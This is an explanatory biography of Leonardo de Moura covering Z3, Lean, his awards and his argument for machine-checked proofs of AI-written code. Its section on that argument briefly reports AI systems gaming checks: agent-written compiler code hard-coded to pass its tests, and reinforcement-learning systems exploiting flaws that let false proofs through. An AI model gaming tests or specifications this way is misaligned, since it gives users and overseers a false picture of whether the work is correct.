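# Leonardo de Moura: career, awards and public views on Z3, Lean and AI

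## Career, employers and awards

Leonardo de Moura is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the use of programs to carry out or check logical deductions. He started two widely used tools: Z3, which answers logical questions without human help, and Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. Since 2023 he has worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. He is also chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean.

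Both tools are used for formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a theorem holds or that a program meets its specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while ordinary testing tries only some inputs. It does not cover requirements left out of the specification.

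Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that automatically decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers, arrays, functions and the like. Lecture slides that de Moura co-wrote (Barrett, Ranise and colleagues, 2010) give a small example with two conditions. The first is that c is 2 more than b. The second is that a function f gives different results for two inputs. One input is the value at position c − 2 of an array after 3 has gone into position b, and the other is c − b + 1. Since c − 2 equals b, the first input is 3. But c − b + 1 is also 3, so no values can satisfy both conditions, because f(3) cannot differ from f(3).

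Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI write proofs that the machine checks step by step. Its kernel, the small part that checks finished proofs, is the part users have to trust, because it should reject a faulty step that arises anywhere else in the system. The kernel had about 8,000 lines of C++ in January 2026, according to de Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026).

### Rio de Janeiro, SRI and Microsoft

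De Moura did all his studies in Brazil. His doctoral thesis at PUC-Rio, the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro, was on static analysis in compilers, which means working out facts about a program from its text without running it. In an interview with Gigante (2026), *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, he said that many papers of the time connected static analysis with model checking, a technique that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated property. His first job, at the Californian research institute SRI International, was on the model checker for SAL, a language for modelling protocols.

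De Moura also learned about SMT solving at SRI, which had a long record in the field. Its researchers had built the proof assistant PVS and worked on Robert Shostak's method for combining decision procedures, the specialised algorithms inside an SMT solver. His last project there was his own SMT solver, Yices. His biography, *About Me*, lists him as the main architect of both SAL and Yices 1.0. The interview suggests a rather smaller role in SAL, since he speaks there of joining work on a model checker that SRI already had.

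Microsoft hired de Moura in 2006 to build an SMT solver. He started Z3 that year at Microsoft Research and worked on it until 2013, when he began Lean. He states in *How the Lean language brings math to coding and coding to math* that he wanted Lean to bridge the gap between automated and interactive provers. By his own count, he worked on only these two projects at Microsoft, spending seven years on Z3 and ten on Lean, though he told Gigante that it feels like the opposite.

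Microsoft had hired de Moura for Z3, and its own engineers used it. But he had no resources for Lean, and he recalled that "it was just me working alone there", although outside collaborators contributed a great deal. Sebastian Ullrich worked with him for three years on the current version.

### AWS and the Lean FRO

De Moura moved to AWS in 2023 and joined its Automated Reasoning Group. He signed as Senior Principal Applied Scientist on 1 August 2026 and as Distinguished Scientist on 15 October, so his title changed between those dates. Lorica (2026) introduces him as "VP and Distinguished Scientist" in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, a podcast published on 29 October. That introduction is the only source for "VP", but the title is plausible because Byron Cook, who started Amazon's automated reasoning work, has the same pair of titles in Lean FRO's *What people are saying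 about Lean*. Most biographies in circulation still give the older title, including those on de Moura's own site, in Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura* and in Lean FRO's *About*, even though that last page has news as late as September 2026.

The job is a research post. De Moura told Gigante that he has never worked on a product team at either company. He said more than 200 people at Amazon work on formal methods, though he did not have the exact figure. Many of them work outside the original group, on products or on verifying services such as the storage system S3.

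AWS uses Lean for at least four projects, which de Moura described in an April 2026 talk (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The best documented is Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules that permit or forbid particular requests to an application. Companies keep these rules separate from the application's code. AWS engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model, for instance that a single applicable "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. Customers run a separate Rust program, about ten times as long as the model. AWS uses testing rather than proof to check that this program matches the model. Every night it feeds roughly 100 million random inputs to both and compares the results. AWS releases a version of Cedar only when the model, the proofs and these tests are up to date.

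In SampCert, a project that Jean-Baptiste Tristan led, the proofs are closer to the running program. SampCert implements differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Small errors in generating the noise have broken this guarantee in real systems. In more than 12,000 lines of Lean, the team proved that its samplers, which generate the noise, draw from exactly the right distributions. Some of the proofs use Fourier analysis from Mathlib, Lean's large community library of mathematics. AWS runs the resulting code in a commercial service, AWS Clean Rooms. A custom tool extracts that code from Lean, so users have to trust the tool as well as the proof.

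Strata, also open source, is a platform for describing the syntax and meaning of programming languages so that tools can be built to verify programs written in them. Waimea, the largest of the four projects, is a compiler for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. A compiler translates source code into instructions a chip can execute, and a mistranslation could ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. Waimea had about 200,000 lines of Lean in April 2026. Each generation of Trainium has several hundred instructions, and the specification changes several times a week, so the team uses Anthropic's model Claude to keep up. Hardware and verification engineers share a simulator written in Lean. In his slides, de Moura calls Waimea a verified compiler but lists the central theorem, that compilation preserves a program's meaning down to machine code, as a long-term goal.

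De Moura separately holds a post at the Lean FRO, which he describes as something he does "in his spare time". He and Ullrich founded the organisation in the summer of 2023 under an umbrella body called Convergent Research. Lean FRO dates the founding to July, while de Moura speaks of a launch in August. Ullrich is head of engineering, and de Moura is chief architect and sits on the board. Lean was de Moura's paid job during his Microsoft years, when it had no staff. It now has 20 engineers and a new release every month.

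De Moura told the same April audience that no single company controls the FRO. Its funding partly supports him. Its funders include the Simons and Sloan foundations and the financier Alex Gerko, who gave $5 million in July 2025 and another $5 million for a separate initiative to support Mathlib. But the FRO has close ties to Amazon, and they grew closer in July 2026, when Amazon's automated reasoning organisation announced the largest single donation in the FRO's history. Amazon employs Lean's chief architect, builds products with Lean and helps to pay for its development. De Moura's employer and his nonprofit therefore both stand to gain when he argues in public for wider use of Lean.

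### Awards

De Moura lists nine awards on his site, dated from 2014 to 2025. His biography also mentions a Haifa award, without a year. This is the 2010 award from the Haifa Verification Conference, an annual meeting in Israel that IBM sponsors. According to R&D World's *Verifying next-generation hardware and software systems*, the recipients won it for their part in building and promoting the SMT research community.

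Clark Barrett and colleagues describe this work in their acceptance slides. In the early 2000s each solver had its own input format and did well on its own test problems, so nobody could easily compare them. Silvio Ranise and Cesare Tinelli led the work on SMT-LIB, a common format and problem library. De Moura organised the first solver competition with Barrett and Aaron Stump in July 2005, and twelve solvers entered. The next year he and Barrett translated thousands of donated problems into the common format. The Haifa award therefore recognises work organising the field, and it brings the count to ten.

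| Year | Awarding body | Kind of prize | Work honoured | Co-recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Haifa Verification Conference | Body of work | Building the SMT community | Clark Barrett, Silvio Ranise, Aaron Stump, Cesare Tinelli |
| 2014 | TACAS conference | Paper | "Z3: An Efficient SMT Solver", as the most influential tool paper of the conference's first 20 years | Nikolaj Bjørner |
| 2015 | ACM SIGPLAN (Programming Languages Software Award) | Tool | Z3 | Nikolaj Bjørner, Christoph Wintersteiger |
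| 2017 | CADE Inc. (Skolem Award) | Paper | "Efficient E-Matching for SMT Solvers", from 2007 | Nikolaj Bjørner |
| 2018 | ETAPS conferences (Test of Time Award) | Paper | "Z3: An Efficient SMT Solver" | Nikolaj Bjørner |
| 2019 | CADE Inc. (Herbrand Award) | Body of work | Contributions to SMT solving | Nikolaj Bjørner |
| 2021 | CAV conference (CAV Award) | Body of work | Foundations of the theory and practice of SMT | 20 others, including Barrett, Bjørner, Stump and Tinelli |
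| 2021 | PLDI conference (distinguished paper) | Paper | "Perceus: Garbage Free Reference Counting with Reuse" | Alex Reinking, Ningning Xie, Daan Leijen |
| 2025 | ACM SIGPLAN (Programming Languages Software Award) | Tool | Lean | Gabriel Ebner, Soonho Kong, Sebastian Ullrich |
| 2025 | CADE Inc. (Skolem Award) | Paper | "The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)", from 2015 | Soonho Kong, Jeremy Avigad, Floris van Doorn, Jakob von Raumer |

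De Moura shared all ten awards, six of them with Bjørner, his colleague on Z3 at Microsoft Research. The awards overlap somewhat, since the 2014 and 2018 prizes honour the same paper and TACAS is one of the conferences that make up ETAPS. The Herbrand Award is formally for a body of work, but the summary in Microsoft Research's *News & features* also ties it to Z3. Including that award, four are for Z3 in some form and two are for Lean. The PLDI prize instead went to a paper on how running programs reclaim memory.

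Of the ten awards, the 2021 CAV Award is shared among the most people. CAV named 21 recipients and splits the $10,000 prize equally, so each receives less than $500. The award is good evidence that de Moura belongs among the founders of SMT solving, but it is little help in judging how much he contributed compared with the other twenty.

CAV's page confirms the 2021 award, and Microsoft Research records the ETAPS and Herbrand prizes. The source for the PLDI prize and the 2014 TACAS prize is de Moura's own list, and the table names his co-authors on those papers as co-recipients.

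Skolem Awards are easy to misdate because they go to old papers. CADE Inc., which runs the Conference on Automated Deduction, usually gives the prize ten years or more after publication, to a paper that has "passed the test of time". Its *Skolem Award* page lists each prize under the conference where the paper first appeared. De Moura and Bjørner received their award in August 2017, but the page lists it under 2007, and the citation further down misprints the paper's year as 2001. *The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, presented Lean in 2015 and won the award in July 2025.

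The two prizes for tools come from SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery. It gives the award for software with a significant impact on programming-language research, implementations and tools. Z3 received it in 2015. Microsoft Research's *Z3 wins 2015 ACM SIGPLAN Award* (2015) reports that the company's developers had used Z3 to solve more than a billion constraints from SAGE, a tool used to find security holes. ACM SIGPLAN praised Z3's developers for years of improvements made in close contact with users, and called Z3 "the unquestioned leader" among decision procedures for program analysis and synthesis. Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* mentions that Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University nominated Z3. Avigad was by then also working on Lean, and co-authored the 2015 paper.

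The citation for Lean ten years later is quite different. *Lean won the SIGPLAN Programming Languages Software Award 2025* (Neto, 2025) reproduces it from the award slide. After one sentence on Lean's theoretical and engineering foundations, the citation turns to what other people have done with the system. It lists Mathlib, then more than 1.8 million lines long, Cedar, SampCert, and proofs that mathematicians checked at the request of Peter Scholze or under the lead of Terence Tao, both Fields Medal winners. It ends with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and the startup Harmonic, and calls Lean "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning". The four recipients all worked on Lean itself, and the volunteers who wrote Mathlib did not share the prize, though the citation credits them.

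## How Z3 and Lean work, and why he moved from one to the other

### How Z3 searches

Z3 divides its work between a search engine and a set of theory solvers. The search engine sets each atomic claim in a formula, such as x > 2, to true or false without doing any arithmetic. A theory solver then checks whether the choices made so far can all hold together. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer, de Moura and others, describes this loop.

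In one example, the numbers x and y must satisfy four conditions: (x > 2 or y > 2), x + y < 3, x ≥ 1, and y ≥ 1.

1. The last three conditions leave no choice, so the search engine sets them to true at once.
2. The engine guesses that x > 2 is true. The arithmetic solver combines x > 2 with y ≥ 1 and gets x + y > 3, which contradicts x + y < 3.
3. The solver returns this conflict as a new clause: at least one of x > 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y < 3 must be false. Two of them are already fixed as true, so the clause amounts to "x > 2 is false". The engine undoes its guess and keeps the clause.
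4. Since x > 2 is false, the first condition forces y > 2. The solver combines y > 2 with x ≥ 1 and again gets x + y > 3.
5. The engine has no guess left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

If the second condition were x + y < 5, the first guess would succeed, and Z3 could return values such as x = 3 and y = 1.

The new clause saves little work here, but in a formula with thousands of claims it rules out every later combination that contains the same conflict. A theory solver can also work out whether a claim is true or false before it is guessed. The claims x + y < 3 and y ≥ 1 imply x < 2, so the arithmetic solver could have set x > 2 to false at the start.

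Another solver handles equality by sorting terms into classes whose members are known to be equal, and merging classes when a new equality connects them. Bjørner and colleagues give the example a = f(f(a)), a = f(f(f(a))) and a ≠ f(a), where f can be any function. The two equalities put a, f(f(a)) and f(f(f(a))) into one class. Since a equals f(f(a)), applying f to both gives f(a) = f(f(f(a))), so f(a) joins the class too, which contradicts a ≠ f(a).

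### Statements about all values

Program verification also needs statements such as "for all x, f(g(x)) = x". Z3 cannot try every x, so it looks for particular values worth substituting. Its main method is E-matching, which searches for terms that match a pattern, either as written or after replacing parts of them with terms known to be equal.

Suppose the other facts are a = g(b) and f(a) ≠ b, and the pattern is f(g(x)). No term in the formula is written in that form, but a and g(b) are in the same class, so f(a) equals f(g(b)), which fits the pattern with x = b. Substituting b into the general statement gives f(g(b)) = b. So f(a) = b, which contradicts f(a) ≠ b.

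A large verification problem can have thousands of patterns, and the set of terms to match them against keeps changing during the search. De Moura and Bjørner made this matching much faster in *Efficient E-Matching for SMT Solvers* (2007), which later won them a Skolem Award. They compiled the patterns into "code trees", which match many patterns at once, and added an index to find terms that might newly match after two classes merge.

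E-matching can still miss a proof. Suppose the facts are g(a) = g(b) and a ≠ b, with the same general statement that f(g(x)) = x for all x. No term begins with f, so the pattern f(g(x)) matches nothing and Z3 misses the proof. The looser pattern g(x) matches twice and yields f(g(a)) = a and f(g(b)) = b, which imply a = b and contradict a ≠ b. But looser patterns produce more instances, and some produce them endlessly. Microsoft's guide to Z3 describes a rule that if x is a subtype of y, then "array of x" is a subtype of "array of y". Each use of the rule creates a new term that triggers it again. Z3 has heuristics to break such loops, but no procedure can decide every formula with "for all" statements, so it sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

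### What Microsoft used Z3 for

Z3 did well at finding bugs. SAGE, which Patrice Godefroid developed at Microsoft, runs a program on some input and records the condition at each branch. It then uses Z3 to find an input that would take a different branch. Bjørner and de Moura's 2008 tutorial, *SMT Solvers in Program Analysis and Verification*, illustrates the same loop with a related tool, Pex. In the example, a test creates a list with capacity c and adds an item. Pex first tries c = 0 and records that c is not negative and that c equals the current number of items, zero. To reach new code, it uses Z3 to find a c that is neither negative nor zero, and gets 1. It then uses Z3 to find a negative c and gets −1, which triggers the program's error handling.

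Microsoft had good reason to pay for this kind of testing. In his talk *From Z3 to Lean, Efficient Verification*, de Moura (2017) said each security bulletin cost Microsoft millions of dollars. Most attacks arrive through files or network packets, and a browser has to read dozens of file formats. By 2017, Z3 had solved more than five billion constraints that SAGE generated while checking Windows 8 and Office. In a June 2025 keynote, de Moura credited SAGE with catching thousands of defects.

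Microsoft also built Z3 into version 2.0 of its Static Driver Verifier, for Windows 7. That tool replaces a driver with a simplified program that tracks only whether certain claims are true. If the simplified program can reach an error, Z3 checks whether the real driver could follow the same path. If it could not, the tool adds claims to the simplified program and tries again.

Proving that a program has no bugs of a given kind is harder. A verifier such as Microsoft's Boogie turns the program and its specification into formulas. To show that x := x + 1 makes x positive whenever x starts at zero or above, the verifier uses Z3 to check whether x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ 0 can both hold. The answer "unsatisfiable" proves the property. Real programs produce many such formulas, often with "for all" statements, and Z3 must show that every one is unsatisfiable.

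### Brittle proofs and the start of Lean

De Moura names brittleness as Z3's main weakness in this second job, meaning that small edits to a program could break its proofs. In *Creator of Lean*, an August 2026 interview on The Peterman Pod, he gave the example of changing "A and B" to "B and A" in a formula. The meaning is the same, but Z3 may no longer find the proof. Its hand-written heuristics decide which guesses and instances to try first, and a harmless change can send the search down a different path. Users would complain to him that Z3 could not find proofs they already knew.

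This is tolerable in bug finding, where a failed query means one lost test, but a team that verifies a whole program needs every proof to keep working after every edit. De Moura's 2017 slides list proof stability and scalability as the main problems, and name Microsoft's Hyper-V and the research projects Ironclad, IronFleet and Everest as places where they arose. So this explanation for Lean is at least nine years old and predates the current interest in AI. The talks give examples but no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how common the problem was.

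Users can also do little when Z3 fails. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that a Z3 proof effectively has one step, "solve". He began Lean so that people could use automation where it worked and write out the remaining steps themselves.

### Proofs as typed terms

In most programming languages a type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean a proposition is also a type, and its values are its proofs. Lean defines n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd is therefore a pair consisting of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1, which Lean confirms by calculating both sides.

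Larger proofs are functions. A proof of "P implies Q" takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof of "for all n, P(n)" takes any number n and returns a proof of P(n). The type of the result depends on the value of n, so logicians call this system dependent type theory. Ordinary programs can use dependent types too. For example, a division function can require its caller to supply a proof that the divisor is not zero.

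De Moura considered basing Lean on higher-order logic, a simpler foundation that is much easier to implement. Jeremy Avigad, Lean's first user, persuaded him that higher-order logic would never attract leading mathematicians, because they work with whole structures, such as groups and rings, as objects. A function that takes a group and returns a new group is simple to write in dependent type theory but needs awkward encodings in higher-order logic. De Moura acknowledges that some people say the encodings work for them.

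Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Users write tactics, and these build the term. De Moura's slides prove in four tactics that the square of an odd number is odd:

| Tactic | What it does | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `intro ⟨k₁, e₁⟩` | Assumes that n is odd, and names the number k₁ and the equation n = 2k₁ + 1 | n × n is odd |
| `simp [e₁, odd]` | Replaces n with 2k₁ + 1 and unfolds the definition of "odd" | Some k satisfies (2k₁ + 1)(2k₁ + 1) = 2k + 1 |
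| `exists 2 * k₁ * k₁ + 2 * k₁` | Supplies a value for k | (2k₁ + 1)(2k₁ + 1) = 2(2k₁k₁ + 2k₁) + 1 |
| `lia` | Proves the equation by arithmetic | Nothing |

The finished term is a function. It takes n and a proof that n is odd, which contains k₁, and returns the number 2k₁² + 2k₁ with a proof of the last equation. The kernel checks only this term, by working out its type and comparing that type with the theorem. If the user had supplied 2k₁² for k, the two sides of the equation would differ by 4k₁, and `lia` would fail.

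### From a prototype to Lean 4

De Moura and Soonho Kong started coding Lean in the autumn of 2013. The first version was a prototype for learning the basics of type theory. Lean 2, which they and their colleagues presented in 2015, was usable and had perhaps thirty users, but de Moura told Gigante that it lacked a good framework for tactics.

Lean 3 fixed that in 2016. De Moura added an interpreter so that users could write tactics in Lean itself, with access to the system's data structures and procedures. His 2017 slides include two examples, an automatic prover in 2,200 lines and a roughly 200-line tactic by Johannes Hölzl that carries results from the natural numbers over to the integers. Users also wrote linters, which check whether contributions follow a project's conventions.

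This was popular enough that de Moura decided to write nearly all of Lean in Lean. He and Sebastian Ullrich began Lean 4 in 2018, and many people expected them to fail. The compiler had to be able to compile itself, so they first cut the language down to the features they needed. Then they fed the compiler roughly 100,000 lines of their own code. The first file failed, and they worked through the files one at a time, fixing bugs and reconciling differences between the old C++ system and the new one. Some of the code needed proofs, which they wrote without interactive help. De Moura compared that to programming in assembly language. Lean 4 compiled itself at the end of 2020.

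Lean 4 also changed the language's syntax and semantics, so older proofs no longer worked. That seemed a minor problem in 2018, when Mathlib had 40,000 lines and somebody could have rewritten it from scratch. By the time Lean 4 was ready, Mathlib had more than a million lines. Some people predicted a split like the one between Python 2 and Python 3, which divided Python users for years, but volunteers finished porting the whole library to Lean 4 in 2023.

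De Moura gave Gigante three reasons why Lean spread: listening to users, scalability and extensibility. Avigad could ask for a feature and have it the same day, and de Moura chose dependent type theory because he listened to Avigad. By scalability, de Moura means making Lean fast enough for the problems people bring to it. He first made Lean extensible because he lacked staff at Microsoft, and users could build what he had no time for. About 50,000 of Mathlib's more than two million lines are now such extensions. Without asking de Moura any questions, the mathematician Patrick Massot wrote an extension that makes students' proofs look like textbook English or French.

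De Moura, who designed Lean, calls himself "completely biased" about its rivals, and these reasons concern its design. Answering a similar question on The Peterman Pod, he also cited the size of Mathlib and a forum where newcomers got answers within five minutes. Both result partly from Lean's popularity and attract more users, so Lean's design alone probably does not explain its spread.

### SMT methods inside Lean

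By 2017 Lean could pass a goal to Z3 through a translator that turned the Lean statement into a Z3 query, much as Boogie does with a program. But when Z3 answers only "unsatisfiable", Lean's kernel has no proof to check. As an alternative, de Moura and Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO released a tactic called `grind` in 2025, with Lean 4.22. It applies the methods of SMT solvers directly to Lean's terms.

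Dependent types make this difficult. In *A Decade of Lean*, de Moura (2025) gives the example of an array lookup at position 2 + i − 1. The lookup carries a proof that 2 + i − 1 is within the array, and simplifying the position to i + 1 leaves that proof with the wrong type. Lean has to generate a theorem to correct the mismatch. De Moura and Daniel Selsam had worked on this kind of equality reasoning in *Congruence Closure in Intensional Type Theory* (2017), and hoped it could become the foundation of a robust prover.

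The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares grind's method to a shared whiteboard. The tactic assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. Its engines read the facts on the board, add new ones, and share the same classes of equal terms. One of these engines is E-matching, and the example with f(g(x)) = x works much as it does in Z3.

De Moura (2026) shows several engines working together in his Stanford lecture *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean*. Suppose a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7, and f returns natural numbers. The goal is to prove that f(a⁴ + b⁴) + f(9 − c⁴) is not 1. The algebra solver derives a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴. The equality engine deduces that the two values of f are equal, so their sum is twice a natural number. The integer solver finishes the proof, since twice a natural number cannot be 1.

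The `grind` tactic is weak at the kind of search Z3 does well. The blog post *lean smt* describes it as "kind of like an SMT solver without the SAT part", where SAT is the search over true-or-false values. De Moura's comparison is less stark, because `grind` does split cases and backtrack, but he lists conflict analysis, the step that produces new clauses, only on the SMT side. Puzzles that need thousands or millions of case splits overwhelm `grind`, so for those he directs users to another tactic, `bv_decide`, which calls an outside solver and checks its certificate inside Lean.

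De Moura also argues that `grind` makes proofs less fragile. His example is a program that simplifies nested if-then-else expressions. Another author's Lean solution took about 300 lines, while `grind` proves the program correct in one line after a companion tactic splits the cases. The same line still works when he replaces the program's hash table with a tree. This is only one favourable example, and *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) describes a familiar problem. The tactic depends on hand-tuned heuristics, and a change that helps it find one proof can make it lose another. The researchers therefore tried their own improvements only after the standard `grind` had failed, and one improvement proved five theorems on which the standard version ran out of time.

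So `grind` shares some of Z3's brittleness, but its users have more ways to deal with it. They can supply an intermediate step by hand, or run the variant `grind?`, which writes out the exact steps that worked as a script. The resulting script no longer depends on how the surrounding library labels its theorems. By February 2026 Mathlib used `grind` about 3,400 times, and de Moura reports that it shortened proofs by 28% on average.

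### What users have to trust

When Z3 finds a formula satisfiable, it returns values that anyone can check by substitution. Verification relies on the answer "unsatisfiable", which is harder to check. Z3 can produce a proof, but a user who accepts the answer without one is trusting the search engine, the theory solvers and the matching code. A bug in any of them could make a false claim appear proved. The user also has to trust the verifier that translated the program into formulas.

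A bug in `grind` should not cause that kind of damage, because the kernel checks the proof term the tactic produces. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that a high-performance kernel takes about 5,000 lines of code, and that users should be able to write their own. But the kernel has had bugs too, and users still have to check that the theorem states what they meant.

Outside solvers can get the same protection if Lean rebuilds their proofs. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Lean-SMT* for cvc5, a solver similar to Z3, and report a smaller trusted core without much loss of speed. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many proofs users currently lose by requiring this protection. On a set of problems about integers, `grind` proved 541, while a tactic that accepts cvc5's answers without checking them solved 1,137. On a set about natural numbers,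 the totals were 812 and 1,486.

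## His case for machine-checked proof of what AI writes

In June 2025, de Moura gave a keynote at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, and spent most of it on mathematics and software before turning to AI. He called machine-checkable proofs "the antidote to hallucinations" (false statements that language models make with confidence). As an example, he asked the audience to imagine checking by hand an AI-written proof as long as the informal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to more than 200 pages. At Cornell that November, he raised AI at the start, in a broader complaint that mathematics, software and AI often rely on manual review or partial testing.

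When de Moura spoke at the University of Minnesota on 30 March 2026, he expected AI to become Lean's main user, and he seldom used Lean's tools directly himself. His Stanford talk of 1 May, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), began with an example of "vibe proving", in which two mathematicians who had resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. He also called Lean's kernel "AI safety infrastructure", arguing that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, will exploit any flaw that lets a false proof through. A week later, in the abstract of a talk at the University of Washington, he wrote that with a machine-checked proof "you do not need to trust the author".

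He made his strongest claim in August, when he told The Peterman Pod that "there's no point testing anymore" because people can now prove the properties they used to test. He has stopped writing unit tests himself. But two minutes after that remark he said that verification complements testing, as he had said in February, so he probably meant that testing is pointless only for properties that someone has already proved.

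In October Lorica introduced verification as a key challenge now that generating code is easy. He and de Moura discussed AI agents, gaps in requirements and models, and a disputed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The titles of de Moura's talks also changed, from "Verified Programming" at PLDI and Cornell to "AI Collaboration" in Washington. In the autumn he spoke at New York University on "Machine-Checked Mathematics, Software, and AI".

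### The argument of February 2026

De Moura makes his fullest case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay of 28 February 2026. He starts by claiming that AI writes code faster than people can review it. Google and Microsoft then reported that AI wrote 25–30% of their new code, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had admitted to accepting every change without reading it. Nearly half of AI-generated code failed basic security tests. Review was weak even before AI, when reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, for two years.

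The essay does not directly measure how far reviewers have fallen behind, but other computer scientists share the worry. *Beyond Code* (2026), a report from the Computing Research Association, finds that automated code generation "outpaces human auditing capacity".

De Moura argues that testing is not enough because tests cover only some inputs. He imagines an AI that rewrites a library for encrypted web connections. The new code passes every test, but one branch depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker can learn the key by timing the program. Requiring a proof that the running time never depends on the key would expose the fault. He also cites a real case, a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. He says it contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite and will not work more generally.

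De Moura concludes that "a proof cannot be gamed". That is true of the proof itself if the kernel is sound, but an AI can still meet a weak specification in a way nobody wanted. In the encryption example, the proof helps only because someone thought to require constant running time.

He also argues that proofs now take little work because of AI. He told The Peterman Pod that verification used to take about ten times as long as writing the program, and that later edits kept breaking the proofs. Now AI repairs them. In the essay he reports that one mathematician and an AI agent formalised the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, in 25,000 lines of Lean, while an earlier formalisation took dozens of people more than a year. In his Washington slides, he adds that Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts, in 27 working days instead of an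 estimated five to six months. An expert led each project, so these cases are better evidence that AI saves experts work than that it makes proofs nearly effortless for everyone.

If AI writes both the code and the proof, people still have to write the specification. De Moura considers this easier than writing fast code, partly because a slow and obvious program can serve as the specification. In Minnesota he showed a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. He asked an AI for a version that keeps its own list of unfinished work instead of calling itself repeatedly, and for a proof that both versions always return the same result. The AI wrote about 70 lines of code and proof without supervision.

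Using a slow program as the specification for a fast one works well when only the result matters. It would not help with the encryption library, because the slow program does not specify how long the fast one may take or what information it may leak. Some programs also have no settled specification. De Moura's example on The Peterman Pod was Lean's own simplifier, whose users keep asking for different behaviour.

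His last requirement is that the verifier be open source, have a small kernel that people can audit completely, and not be under any single vendor's control. A company that supplied both the AI and the checker would have a conflict of interest.

Lean meets most of this standard because it is an open-source nonprofit project, and outsiders have written their own kernels for it. But de Moura's employer, AWS, also uses AI to rewrite software for customers, including 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota, an example the essay mentions. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that Amazon's donations are meant to speed up the use of Lean to verify software and hardware, which the nonprofit had lacked the money to pursue seriously. AWS could hardly weaken the kernel unnoticed, since anyone can inspect it or check proofs with another one, but it probably has some influence over what Lean's developers work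 on next.

### The zlib experiment

The essay's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. She had Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, convert the compression library zlib from C to Lean. There were four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
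3. Claude stated and proved key properties as theorems.
4. Claude began an optimised version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem is that any data smaller than one gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes), compressed at any level and then decompressed, is returned unchanged. The limit comes from a step budget that Claude used in the proof. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed it. However, he told an audience in Minnesota that the proof holds "for every possible input", which is incorrect because of the size limit.

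The round-trip theorem also covers only part of what people want from zlib. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The essay relies on the test suite in step 2 to check agreement with the C library, so the experiment is a poor argument for giving up tests.

The result is still impressive. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that Morrison finished the main work in a week, and that six months earlier he would have called it impossible. He writes in the essay that Claude had "minimal human guidance", though on the podcast he described a very complicated prompt.

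In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested the Lean version, lean-zip, and reported the results on his blog, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then asked Claude to find faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which test a program with huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. It found two bugs in 105 million runs.

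One was a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A 156-byte file can be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program tries to reserve that much memory. The round-trip theorem still holds, because it covers compression and decompression, and nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. But the crash shows that lean-zip as a whole had not been proved correct.

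The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports running programs. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, but the program can read far more data into them. When Gopinathan wrote, every version of Lean 4 had the bug and a fix was pending.

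This bug does not make the round-trip theorem false either, because the kernel checks a claim about the function as Lean defines it, while the compiler and runtime make that definition executable. The bug does undercut the essay's claim that everything except the kernel lies outside the trust boundary. That claim is fair for a theorem in mathematics, but anyone who runs verified software also has to trust the compiler and runtime.

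Claude found no memory errors in the code generated from lean-zip itself, which Gopinathan called the remarkable part. This is probably due largely to the Lean language, which checks array accesses and manages memory whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so they did little to test whether the output was correct.

### Game moves and readable statements

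Ten days before the zlib essay, de Moura argued in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* that the choice of proof assistant matters more than before if AI writes the proofs. He compares each tactic to a "game move". With only basic moves, an AI needs hundreds of steps for routine reasoning. It can complete them, just as a language model can work through long arithmetic, but a better tool does the same reasoning in one step and leaves the AI to choose the strategy. Short proofs also make better training data, which leads to better AI provers and then to larger libraries.

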